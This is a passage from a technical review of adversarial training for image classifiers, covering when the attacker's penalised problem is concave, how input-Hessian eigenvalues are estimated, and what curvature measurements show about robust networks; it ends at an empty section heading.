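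An example from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shows how badly ascent can fail when the penalty is too weak. Their loss has two smooth bumps in a plane, of heights 200 and 500, and the penalty weight is 3. Ascent from the data point (−1, 1) climbs the lower bump and reaches a penalised loss of about 126. Ascent from (1, −1) climbs the higher bump to a point that would have given the first data point a penalised loss of about 415.

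With these results in place of the true φ_γ, the certificate at a budget of 21.7 is about 324. Moving both data points to the higher bump uses that budget, averaged over the two points, and gives a loss of about 469, so the certificate is not a valid upper bound. The Hessian check would have given a warning, because the largest eigenvalues at the two data points are about 73 and 180, far above 2γ = 6.

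But a problem can also pass the check at the data point and fail further away. Suppose a logistic regression model with one input gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at the data point, and moving the input by t lowers the log-odds of that class by t. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so it rises from 0.0099 at the data point to 0.25 where p is one half.

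With γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 and the data point passes easily. Ascent from the data point stops at t ≈ 0.11, where the penalised loss is 0.011. The true maximum is near t = 9.95, where the model misclassifies with high confidence and the penalised loss is 0.41. The problem would be strongly concave everywhere only if γ were above 0.125.

Cross-entropy is therefore flattest around the inputs that a model classifies most confidently, and a well-trained model classifies many of its training inputs this way. The 98% on MNIST may partly reflect this confidence rather than low curvature along the adversary's path. Computing Hessians along that path, including at the point where ascent stops, would be a stronger check, though it would still cover only selected points.

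A network that passes the concavity check at its training points may also fail it on new images. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the sizes of the gradient and the Hessian differ between training and test data. A certificate for test images should therefore include a check on those images.

For ReLU networks, the check can be meaningless. The function max(0, x) has zero curvature everywhere except at its kink, so almost every point passes for any penalty γ > 0. But with γ = 1 and a data point at −0.1, the penalised objective has two local maxima, one at −0.1 with value 0 and a higher one at 0.4 with value 0.15. For any γ > 0, a data point less than 1/(4γ) to the left of the kink has a higher maximum on the other side, so raising γ shrinks this region but doesn't eliminate it.

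Sinha and colleagues prove NP-hardness by a reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT, and their proof also concerns ReLU networks. They recommend smooth networks to anyone who wants a guarantee.

Chu bounds the Wasserstein worst case without assuming smoothness. For each cost, Chu takes the largest rise in loss that any training image allows at that cost, then bounds the resulting curve from above with the lowest concave curve that covers it. Computing the original curve is itself an inner maximisation, however, so for neural networks Chu uses a looser score that can be computed layer by layer.

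The experiments of Sinha and colleagues don't show whether their ascent found the true maxima either. They plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data, and the two were almost equal near the budget used in training. But they computed both by solving penalised problems, using various penalty weights for the worst-case loss. If ascent had stopped short of the maxima in both calculations, the curves could still have agreed.

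### What concavity costs the adversary

A high price makes the problem easier partly by leaving less to find. Take a loss that rises by a + 2.5a² when the adversary moves a distance a along the gradient. The gradient has length 1 and the curvature along it is 5. After the penalty, the adversary maximises a + 2.5a² − γa². If γ is above 2.5, the best move is

$$a^*=\frac{1}{2\gamma-5}.$$

At or below 2.5 there is no maximum, because moving further always increases the adversary's objective. The last column of the table assumes that the loss's curvature in every other direction lies between 0 and 5, and that ascent uses the best constant step size.

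| Price γ | Best move | Rise in loss | Ascent steps sufficient to cover 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 5 | 67.5 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 50 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 | 2 |

Someone who knew the exact curvature could set the penalty weight just above 2.5 and keep a strong adversary. With a safe but loose curvature bound of 100, the weight would have to exceed 50, and the adversary would barely change the input.

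This is the core of the objection Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues raised in 2026. They point out that even the simpler constant limiting how fast a network's output changes is NP-hard to compute, and that upper bounds on it reach the order of 10⁶ for AlexNet, an early image classifier. They expect L_zz to be at least as hard to bound. They argue that a penalty on perturbation large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that adversarial training becomes almost the same as ordinary training.

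Loose curvature bounds are only part of the problem, because requiring concavity can weaken the adversary even when the curvature is known exactly. In a two-class linear model with weight vector w, the curvature peaks at ‖w‖²/4, so concavity everywhere requires γ > ‖w‖²/8. With γ at that threshold, the adversary's best move lowers the log-odds of the correct class by at most four times the final probability of the wrong class. Raising that probability to one half therefore requires the log-odds to start at 2 or less. This means the adversary can flip a prediction only if the model's initial confidence in the correct class is below about 88%, whatever the size of the weights. Doubling γ lowers this limit to about 73%. Such an adversary would have little effect on a model that is 99% confident on most images.

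The objection applies in full to a penalty that guarantees concavity, and the MNIST results don't contradict it. At γ ≈ 0.37, training with the penalised problem gave more robustness to PGD attacks than training with FGSM or PGD, so the adversary was having an effect. But Sinha and colleagues had checked concavity only at the data points, where it can hold with a much smaller penalty than concavity along the whole path requires. A penalty chosen by this local check can leave a useful adversary, but it doesn't guarantee concavity.

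On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained networks with a penalty weight of 30, which they regard as in the non-concave range, and tested them with AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Training with ascent from each image separately gave 48.86% robust accuracy, slightly below the 50.26% from ordinary PGD training. Also trying the solutions found for other images in the batch raised accuracy to 54.47%. Their best method, which trains a second network to produce the perturbations, reached 57.71%. They attribute the gains to a lower Monge gap, which measures wasted movement and is another measure of an attack's shortfall.

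If the penalised problem had been strongly concave and every solver had run to convergence, all three would have found the same perturbations. The differences in final accuracy suggest that they didn't. This evidence is indirect, because a second network also restricts which perturbations the adversary can produce, and that may help training in other ways. Separate ascent still helped considerably, since the network without adversarial training kept only 0.20% accuracy.

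Sinha and colleagues claimed only "small to moderate" robustness from the start. They found diminishing gains as they lowered the penalty on perturbations. Their method did worse than its competitors against large perturbations, especially when the attack limited the change to each pixel. They describe efficiently training systems that are certifiably secure against large perturbations as an open problem.

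### When a fixed ball is small enough

Most adversarial training uses a fixed limit, not a price. A similar guarantee exists for a Euclidean ball of radius ε around the original image x₀, if the ball is small compared with the gradient. Suppose that L_zz limits how fast the input gradient changes within the ball, and that

$$\|\nabla\ell(x_0)\|>2L_{zz}\,\varepsilon.$$

Then FOSC is zero at exactly one point of the ball, and that point is the global maximum. The loss needn't be concave.

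The proof turns the limit back into a price. Within the ball, the gradient can change by at most L_zz ε, so it stays longer than L_zz ε everywhere and is never zero. Any stationary point x̂ must therefore lie on the boundary, with the gradient pointing straight outward:

$$\nabla\ell(\hat x)=\mu(\hat x-x_0),\qquad \mu=\frac{\|\nabla\ell(\hat x)\|}{\varepsilon}>L_{zz}.$$

Subtracting the penalty (μ/2)‖x − x₀‖² from the loss gives a function that is strongly concave on the ball, because μ is larger than L_zz. Its gradient is zero at x̂, so x̂ is its only maximum. No other point in the ball has a larger penalty than x̂, so x̂ still has a higher loss than every other point when the penalties are added back. The same argument applies to every stationary point, so there can be only one.

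The same threshold appears in Polyak's *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization* (2001). Polyak proved that a smooth map with several outputs sends a small enough ball to a convex set, and used this to show that duality holds for non-convex problems restricted to such a ball. For a single loss, the image of a ball is just an interval, so proving that the maximum is unique requires the separate argument above.

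With a gradient of length 1 and L_zz = 5, the condition covers radii below 0.1. The factor 2 in the condition can't be improved, as the following example shows. When the adversary changes two pixels by a and b, the loss rises by a − 2.5a² + 2.5b². Once ε exceeds 0.1, the single maximum on the circle of radius ε splits into two. At ε = 0.15, they lie at (0.1, 0.112) and (0.1, −0.112), with a rise of 0.106. Ascent from the centre follows the gradient to (0.15, 0) and stops there. FOSC is zero at that point, even though the rise is only 0.094.

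The second half of the proof also gives a test to run after an attack. If the attack has stopped at a boundary point where the gradient points exactly outward, and the gradient there is longer than ε times the largest upward curvature anywhere in the ball, the attack has found the global maximum. For the earlier loss with curvature 5 along the gradient, the gradient at distance ε has length 1 + 5ε, which always exceeds 5ε, so this test works at every radius, while the condition at the centre fails once ε reaches 0.1. The test still needs a curvature bound for the whole ball, which an eigenvalue at one point doesn't provide.

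At the radius of 0.5 used on CIFAR-10, the condition at the centre requires the gradient's length to exceed L_zz, which is difficult with cross-entropy. In the two-class linear model, the condition can hold over a ball large enough to flip the prediction only if the model's initial confidence in the correct class is below about 66%. But this model's loss is easy to maximise at any radius, so failing the condition doesn't show that a problem is hard. If the attack instead maximises the wrong class's lead over the correct one, the objective is linear, L_zz is zero, and the condition holds for every ε.

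For the usual box, no radius is small enough in general to rule out multiple maxima. If a perturbation (a, b) with |a|, |b| ≤ ε raises the loss by a + 2.5b², the corners (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) are tied maxima however small ε is. FOSC is also zero between them at (ε, 0), which is not a maximum. *An extension of the Polyak convexity principle with application to nonconvex optimization* (Uderzo, 2017) extends Polyak's theorem from balls to uniformly convex sets. In finite dimensions, these are bounded convex sets with no straight segments in their boundary, which excludes boxes.

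A box needs a different condition. If every component of the input gradient keeps its sign throughout the box, the corner that FGSM picks is the only stationary point and the global maximum. With 3,072 components, some will probably be close enough to zero to change sign.

Flat faces also cause trouble for the penalised problem. A penalty on the square of the largest pixel change depends only on the pixel that changes most. The others can change by up to the same amount without increasing the penalty, so it adds no downward curvature in those directions, however large its weight. Sinha and colleagues had to use a heuristic solver for this penalty.

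Applying the results for Euclidean balls to the box would mean enclosing it in a very large ball. The ball's radius would be 1.74 for the standard CIFAR-10 box, with ε = 8/255, and 8.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.3, which is almost the average Euclidean norm of an MNIST image.

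## How are input-space curvature and eigenvalue spectra measured?

The concavity check for the penalised problem compares the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian with 2γ. Computing that eigenvalue is hard because the matrix is so large. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian is 3,072 × 3,072 and fills only about 38 megabytes, but computing each column takes roughly two gradient evaluations, so the full matrix takes about as much computation as 600 runs of PGD-10. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has 22.7 billion entries and fills about 91 gigabytes.

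*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) describes computing the input Hessian as infeasible. That is fair for the paper's method, which penalises curvature at every training step, but computing the Hessian for a few CIFAR-10 images is feasible, though slow.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Most methods for finding eigenvalues need only the product Hv of the Hessian H with a chosen vector v. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves in the direction v. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute it exactly without forming H, using about as much computation as a gradient takes.

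In current software, the usual recipe is to differentiate twice. The program computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the input:

$$Hv=\nabla_x\big(\nabla_x\ell(x)\cdot v\big).$$

For the earlier two-pixel loss, 2a − 10a² − 0.5b − 25b², the gradient is (2 − 20a, −0.5 − 50b). With v = (1, 1), the inner product is 1.5 − 20a − 50b. Its gradient is (−20, −50), which is Hv.

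According to a count in *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, computing a Hessian-vector product this way takes as much computation as four forward passes through the network, twice as much as a gradient. *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024) showed that JAX and PyTorch also compute these products efficiently in practice.

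A program can also compute Hessian-vector products for a whole batch at once by summing the losses, since each image's loss depends only on its own pixels. This requires batch normalisation to run in test mode, with fixed statistics. In training mode, each image affects the others' losses, which mixes the products for different images.

The alternative is a finite difference, which compares the gradients at two nearby points:

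$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hv)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

Finite differences take about as much computation as exact products. If the step size h is very small, the two gradients are almost equal, and dividing their difference by h magnifies the rounding errors. *Curvature Propagation Appendix* calls finite differences unreliable and recommends exact products instead. A larger h avoids the rounding problem but measures how the gradient changes over a longer distance instead of the curvature at a point, which can be an advantage for ReLU networks.

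### Power iteration and the problem of sign

Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with Hv and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. vᵀHv then approximates this eigenvalue. To find the next eigenvalue, one repeats the procedure and removes from v, at every step, the part along the eigenvector already found. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, used power iteration to find the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian separately for each image.

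Power iteration finds the eigenvalue largest in magnitude, which may be negative, but concavity depends on the largest *signed* eigenvalue. Suppose that a smooth network's Hessian at a CIFAR-10 image has the eigenvalues 7, 1 and −8 and 3,069 zeros, and that the penalised problem requires every eigenvalue to be below 6. The image fails because of the 7, but power iteration converges to −8. If the program prints vᵀHv, an inattentive user sees −8 and wrongly passes the image. If it prints the length of Hv, which is 8, the image correctly fails, but it would fail even if the 7 were a 5 and the image met the requirement.

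If the first run gives a negative value μ, a second run with Hv − μv in place of Hv can find the largest signed eigenvalue. In the example, this shift adds 8 to every eigenvalue, so they become 15, 9, 0 and 3,069 copies of 8. None is negative, so the second run converges to 15, and subtracting 8 gives 7. If the first run gives a positive value, that value is already the largest signed eigenvalue and no second run is necessary. A much larger shift also works but converges more slowly. With a shift of 1,000, the top eigenvalue would be 1,007 and most of the others 1,000, so separating them would take over a thousand steps.

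Mustafa and colleagues find the largest eigenvalue magnitude with ten steps of gradient ascent on the length of Hv. They want little curvature of either sign, so they don't need a shift.

For any v of length one, vᵀHv is at most the largest eigenvalue. A search for that eigenvalue that stops too early therefore underestimates the upward curvature and makes the problem look more concave than it is. Similarly, an attack that stops too early underestimates the maximum loss. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, needed a penalty just large enough to make a quadratic approximation of the loss concave. With a penalty weight only slightly above half the top eigenvalue, numerical error in that eigenvalue could leave the problem non-concave, so they added a margin of 10.

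### Lanczos iteration

Power iteration throws away every vector except the latest. Lanczos iteration keeps them and extracts more from the same number of products. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives code for the input Hessian of CIFAR networks. It begins with a random vector q₀ of length one, and at step k it does the following:

1. Compute r = Hqₖ.
2. Record αₖ = qₖ·r and subtract αₖqₖ from r.
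3. From the second step on, also subtract βₖ₋₁qₖ₋₁.
4. Record the remaining length βₖ = ‖r‖ and set qₖ₊₁ = r/βₖ.

Granziol's code stops after ten steps, or earlier if βₖ falls below 10⁻⁸. It then builds a small matrix with the α values on the diagonal and the β values on either side of it. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H, usually most accurately at the two ends of the spectrum. Combining the q vectors gives approximate eigenvectors.

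A single run therefore estimates both the largest and the smallest signed eigenvalue without a shift. The estimates always lie inside the true range, so any error in the largest one is still an underestimate. In long runs, rounding errors gradually make the q vectors less perpendicular and can produce false copies of eigenvalues. Careful implementations prevent this by making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

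### Random-vector estimates

Sometimes a summary of the whole spectrum is enough. Let z be a random vector whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

$$\mathbb E[z^\top Hz]=\operatorname{tr}H=\sum_i\lambda_i,\qquad \mathbb E\|Hz\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(H^2)=\sum_i\lambda_i^2 .$$

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues λᵢ, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum on the right. The formula for that sum comes from writing ‖Hz‖² as zᵀHHz, which equals the trace of H(zzᵀ)H, and replacing zzᵀ with its average. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm this way in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), using 100 Gaussian vectors per image.

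The table shows the methods applied to the spectrum from the previous example. The counts for power iteration assume that it starts from a typical random vector and runs until the unwanted directions make up about 1% of v.

| Method | Products Hv | Result for eigenvalues 7, 1, −8 and 3,069 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | about 35 | −8 |
| Second run, shifted by 8 | about 14 more | 7 |
| Lanczos iteration | 4 | 7, 1, 0 and −8 |
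| Trace, 100 Gaussian vectors | 100 | 0, with a standard error of 1.5 |
| Frobenius norm, same vectors | none extra | 10.7, with a standard error of 0.5 |
| Full matrix | 3,072 | the whole spectrum |

Lanczos iteration works so well here because the matrix has only four distinct eigenvalues. The matrix for a real smooth network can have thousands, and a short run then gives only estimates.

The trace can be zero even when the loss curves strongly in two directions, because upward and downward curvature cancel. The Frobenius norm avoids this cancellation but ignores the sign of the curvature. It is also 10 both for a single eigenvalue of 10 and for a hundred eigenvalues of 1, although only the second spectrum passes a concavity test that requires the largest eigenvalue to be below 6. However, the exact Frobenius norm is never below the largest eigenvalue, so a small value is good evidence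 of small curvature.

Looking at the loss along a few random directions is much less informative. If the only non-zero eigenvalue is 7, the curvature along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions averages 7/3,072, or about 0.002, so a plot of the loss along that direction would look flat.

### What the Hessian of a ReLU network contains

ReLU networks have a special structure that makes the exact spectrum cheap to compute but also less informative. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same ReLU units are active. Inside one, the logits (the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities) are exactly linear in the input, so their second derivatives are zero. The cross-entropy loss still curves, because it isn't linear in the logits. Let row i of the matrix J be the input gradient of the logit for class i, let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let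 y have a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\nabla_x\ell=J^\top(p-y),\qquad H=J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J.$$

Singla and colleagues derived this formula for the Hessian. The curvature along a direction u of length one has a simple meaning. If sᵢ is the slope of logit i along u, then

$$u^\top Hu=\sum_i p_is_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_is_i\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the slopes when each class has weight pᵢ. A variance can't be negative, so H is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, and the loss is convex within the region. Yao and colleagues had already proved this, and also that the rank of H (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) is at most the number of classes. The true limit is one lower, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. For CIFAR-10, then, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are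 non-zero.

Ten gradients, one per logit, are therefore enough to compute the entire spectrum for a CIFAR-10 image. Singla and colleagues factor the middle matrix as LLᵀ and set B = JᵀL, so that H = BBᵀ. The much smaller matrix BᵀB has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this replaces a matrix of 150,528 rows with one of 1,000, and the decomposition took about 4.2 seconds for a ResNet-50 on a 2017 graphics card. Alternatively, ten steps of Lanczos iteration give all the non-zero eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image, up to rounding error.

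The same formula rules out strong concavity for the plain loss in any region, since the loss there can only be flat or curve upwards. Yao and colleagues concluded that the adversary's problem is "saddle-free" almost everywhere, while noting that the loss as a whole isn't convex. The exceptions are the kinks where regions meet, and they matter because the loss can have a maximum there. Suppose a network has one input t and gives the correct class log-odds of |t|, which two ReLU units can compute. The loss log(1 + exp(−|t|)) curves upwards on both sides of zero, so every Hessian that a program computes is positive, even though the loss has a sharp peak at zero.

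Yao and colleagues relied on the absence of negative eigenvalues to build a second-order attack, which moves along H⁻¹g instead of the gradient g. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this attack was weaker than the plain gradient, reducing accuracy to 22.93%, compared with 12.37% for a step of the same Euclidean length along g. They suggest that the low rank of H caused numerical problems, which is plausible because a matrix with thousands of zero eigenvalues has no inverse. The direction is also questionable in principle, because multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the step most in the directions where the loss curves upwards most, and an attack maximising a convex function gains most from the curvature in those directions.

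A network with smooth activations has an additional term in its Hessian, the sum over classes of (pᵢ − yᵢ) times the Hessian of logit i. Only this term can produce negative eigenvalues.

Automatic differentiation treats the second derivative of a ReLU unit as zero, even at the kink, so exact Hessian-vector products describe only the linear region that contains the point. For some losses, such as the difference between two logits, these products are zero everywhere in a ReLU network, however often the slope changes nearby. Mustafa and colleagues measure the curvature of this difference, but their theory assumes that it is twice differentiable.

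### Why use a finite step?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose finite differences largely because they wanted to know how the gradient varies across a small neighbourhood of an image. They argued that letting the step size h go to 0 may capture only very local variations that are irrelevant to an attack. Their curvature profiles are therefore eigenvalue spectra at a chosen scale.

For a smooth loss, the finite difference gives the average of Hv along the segment from x to x + hv. For a ReLU network, it also includes the jumps in the gradient at any kinks along the segment. Suppose the slope along some direction jumps by 1 at a distance of 0.5 and is otherwise constant. A step of h = 0.4 gives a curvature of 0 because it doesn't reach the kink. Steps of 0.6, 1 and 5 give 1.67, 1 and 0.2, because the same jump is divided by a longer step. None of these is the true curvature, since the slope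 has no derivative at the kink. Long steps can also hide a ripple in the loss, since the gradient may change a lot and then change back. A sensible choice is a step about as long as the perturbations the adversary may use.

The length of the step depends on h, the length of v and the units of the pixels. In the training penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, h rises from 0 to 1.5 over five passes through the data and then stays constant. The vector v is the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length one, so each of its 3,072 components is ±0.018. A step of 1.5 therefore changes each pixel by 0.027. The paper gives a pixel range of 0 to 255, on which this change is about 1/300 of the usual ε = 8. On a range from 0 to 1, it would be 6.9/255, close to the usual 8/255. The networks may therefore have received inputs between 0 and 1, but the paper doesn't say so. A Gaussian vector used to estimate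 the Frobenius norm has a length of about 55, so the same h would make the step about 55 times as long.

Finite differences with a large h also do not quite satisfy the assumption behind power iteration and Lanczos iteration, which is that each product comes from a fixed symmetric matrix. With a large h, doubling v no longer exactly doubles the result. Assembling the matrix column by column and averaging it with its transpose restores the symmetry, but requires all 3,072 products.

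Some work avoids eigenvalues altogether and measures the change in the gradient along one direction. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, a study of attacks that combine altered inputs with tampered models, use the term "curvature profile" for a single number:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2,$$

where z is the rescaled gradient sign. They took it from the training penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose own curvature profile is the full list of eigenvalues. The number lacks the division by h², so for a loss with constant curvature, doubling h quadruples it. This does no harm in a penalty with an adjustable weight, but it makes values from different papers impossible to compare unless they used the same h.

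There is some support for measuring curvature along the gradient. Singla and colleagues proved that the Hessian of a ReLU network with many classes approaches rank one, with the gradient as its main eigenvector, as the model becomes confident and the remaining classes share the leftover probability equally. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning (a few extra passes of training on adversarial examples). However, if one eigenvalue dominates, the length of Hz with z along the gradient is that eigenvalue times the cosine. The measure would then miss more than half of the ordinary network's curvature but only a tenth of the fine-tuned one's, and so understate the difference between them.

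### Confidence lowers curvature

Cross-entropy flattens at high confidence, which affects every method in this section and can let an image pass the concavity check. In a two-class logistic model, the only non-zero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class and w is the weight vector. In the table, w has length 4. The last column compares the actual rise in loss after a move of 0.5 in the worst direction with the rise that the gradient predicts.

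| Probability of correct class | Top eigenvalue | Gradient length | Actual rise ÷ predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.4 | 2.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 3.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 3.18 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the top eigenvalue falls by a factor of 25 as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Someone comparing two networks by their average curvature might conclude that one has a smoother landscape when it is only more confident.

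The last column divides the top eigenvalue by the gradient length, and this ratio rises from 2 in the first row to almost 4 in the last. As confidence grows, the gradient shrinks even faster than the curvature, so the straight-line prediction gets worse in relative terms. The concavity threshold for the penalised problem applies to the eigenvalue itself, while the ratio is more relevant to whether the gradient at the original image predicts the nearby loss well. The ratio is unstable where the gradient is almost zero.

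Measuring the curvature of the difference between two classes' logits, instead of the cross-entropy, avoids this effect because that difference is linear in the logistic model. In a ReLU network, this measurement needs a finite step.

### Which points, which units and which average?

Confidence also makes the choice of points important, because the model can be confident at both the start and the end of an attack. In the logistic model, moving an input a distance of 2.3 can lower the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.01. The top eigenvalue is 0.16 at both ends but reaches 4 halfway, so the high curvature appears only in Hessians computed near the middle of the path.

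The top input eigenvalue can also differ greatly between training and test images. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks of Yao and colleagues, it was 2.69 on training data and 200.7 on test data. The network classified every training image correctly, with a training loss of 0.001 or less, but only 77.68% of the test images. Its higher confidence on training images could explain much of the difference in eigenvalues. A loss of 0.001 means the correct class has a probability p of about 0.999, at which p(1 − p) is 250 times smaller than at 0.5.

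Gradients and Hessian eigenvalues depend on the units of the input, even when the model is the same. Multiplying all pixel values by s divides the gradient by s and the Hessian by s², so an eigenvalue of 10 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.00015 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many networks also take normalised inputs, with each colour channel's mean subtracted and the result divided by the channel's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in every channel, eigenvalues with respect to the normalised input are 16 times smaller than with respect to the original pixels. If the standard deviation differs between channels, the eigenvectors change as well.

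Multiplying an eigenvalue λ by the squared length of the perturbation gives a quantity that doesn't change when all inputs are rescaled by the same factor. Half of this product is the curvature's contribution to the loss when the perturbation lies along the eigenvector. The corners of the standard CIFAR-10 box are 1.74 from its centre, so even an eigenvalue of 1 could contribute 1.5 to the cross-entropy, a large amount, if its eigenvector pointed at a corner.

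Finally, studies combine images in two ways that give different answers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a spectrum for each of 100 test images and averaged the sorted eigenvalues. Granziol averaged the Hessians over the data set, then computed the eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue of an averaged Hessian can't exceed the average of the top eigenvalues and can be far smaller. If each of 100 images has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 7, and their eigenvectors are all perpendicular, the average top eigenvalue is 7 but the averaged Hessian's top eigenvalue is 0.07. Curvatures of opposite sign can cancel completely. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in the *parameter* Hessian, where the leading eigenvalues were all positive for the full training set but had both signs for a single image.

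Averaging the Hessians suits Granziol's aim of detecting backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding the same small mark to some training images and changing their labels, so the model learns to associate the mark with the attacker's chosen class. Averaging emphasises directions that many images share, so the mark can appear as the top eigenvector. In adversarial training, the adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each image, so the Hessians have to stay separate.

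Averaging spectra over images can hide failures. If the top eigenvalue is 1 for 95 images and 81 for another five, the average is 5. If the check requires a value below 6, the average passes but five images fail. For a concavity check, the useful figure is the share of images that pass, which Sinha and colleagues reported.

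## What do curvature and linearity measurements show about trained models?

Much of the later work on input-space curvature builds on one experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They took a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained normally on CIFAR-10, and computed the curvature profile of its loss at 100 random test images. Then they trained the same network on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through the data and measured again. Because they started from a trained network, they could separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other differences that arise when adversarial training starts from scratch.

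In the ordinary network, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, so the loss curved strongly in a few directions and was almost straight in the rest. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature. The same happened on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

If the loss is flatter, a simple attack should do almost as well as an elaborate one. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255. The DeepFool attack looks for the nearest decision boundary.

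| Attack | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The difference between FGSM and 20 steps of PGD shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the fine-tuned network is more robust but a one-step attack on it is nearly as effective as a 20-step one.

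Higher confidence is unlikely to explain the lower curvature. Cross-entropy does flatten at high confidence, but adversarial training usually makes networks less confident. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, provide independent evidence by measuring the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal logits. Scaling up all the logits together makes a model more confident but doesn't move this surface. In the neighbourhoods of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, the decision boundaries of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were flatter than those of an ordinary one. The difference was larger in directions that lead to nearby adversarial examples than in random directions.

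Paiton and colleagues also criticise earlier formulas for boundary curvature, which they tested on spheres, where the true curvature is one divided by the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's later work was off by about 150,000 on average for a ten-dimensional sphere with a true curvature of 0.1. This error doesn't undermine the 2018 profiles, which are eigenvalues of the cross-entropy Hessian and not boundary curvatures. The criticism of a second formula, from 2016, seems too harsh. That formula's average error was always the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, which is what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce.

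### From curvature to the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also worked out how curvature limits robustness in a two-class problem. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction flips, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and u its eigenvector. If the loss is exactly quadratic around the image and ν is positive, the shortest fooling perturbation r* satisfies

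$$\frac{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2\nu c}-\|g\|}{\nu}\ \le\ \|r^*\|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{(g^\top u)^2+2\nu c}-|g^\top u|}{\nu}.$$

The lower bound follows from the fact that a move of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + να²/2. Setting this equal to c and solving for α gives the shortest length that could raise the loss by c. The upper bound is the distance moved along u, in whichever direction raises the loss, until the loss has risen by c.

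The bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. The average cosine is 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The table assumes a gradient of length 1 and c = 1.

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

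With no curvature, the lower bound would be 1. Raising the curvature from 1 to 10 therefore halves the guaranteed distance, provided that the slope and the gap c stay the same. (The paper also gives a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, but it is negative in every row of this table.)

The slope matters at least as much as the curvature. A linear loss with a gradient of length 4 reaches the threshold after a distance of 0.25, while a loss with a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 10 reaches it after 0.36.

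The quadratic assumption is also strong, and it fails where a model is confident. In the two-class logistic model with weights of length 4, an input that the model classifies correctly with probability 0.99 has a gradient of length 0.04 and a top eigenvalue of 0.16. The gradient points along the top eigenvector, so the two bounds agree, and they put the nearest adversarial example at a distance of 2.70, when the true distance is 1.15. The curvature grows towards the decision boundary, but the bounds use only its value at the input. They are best read as an explanation of why curvature should matter, and they don't certify anything about a trained network.

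### Does reducing curvature make a network robust?

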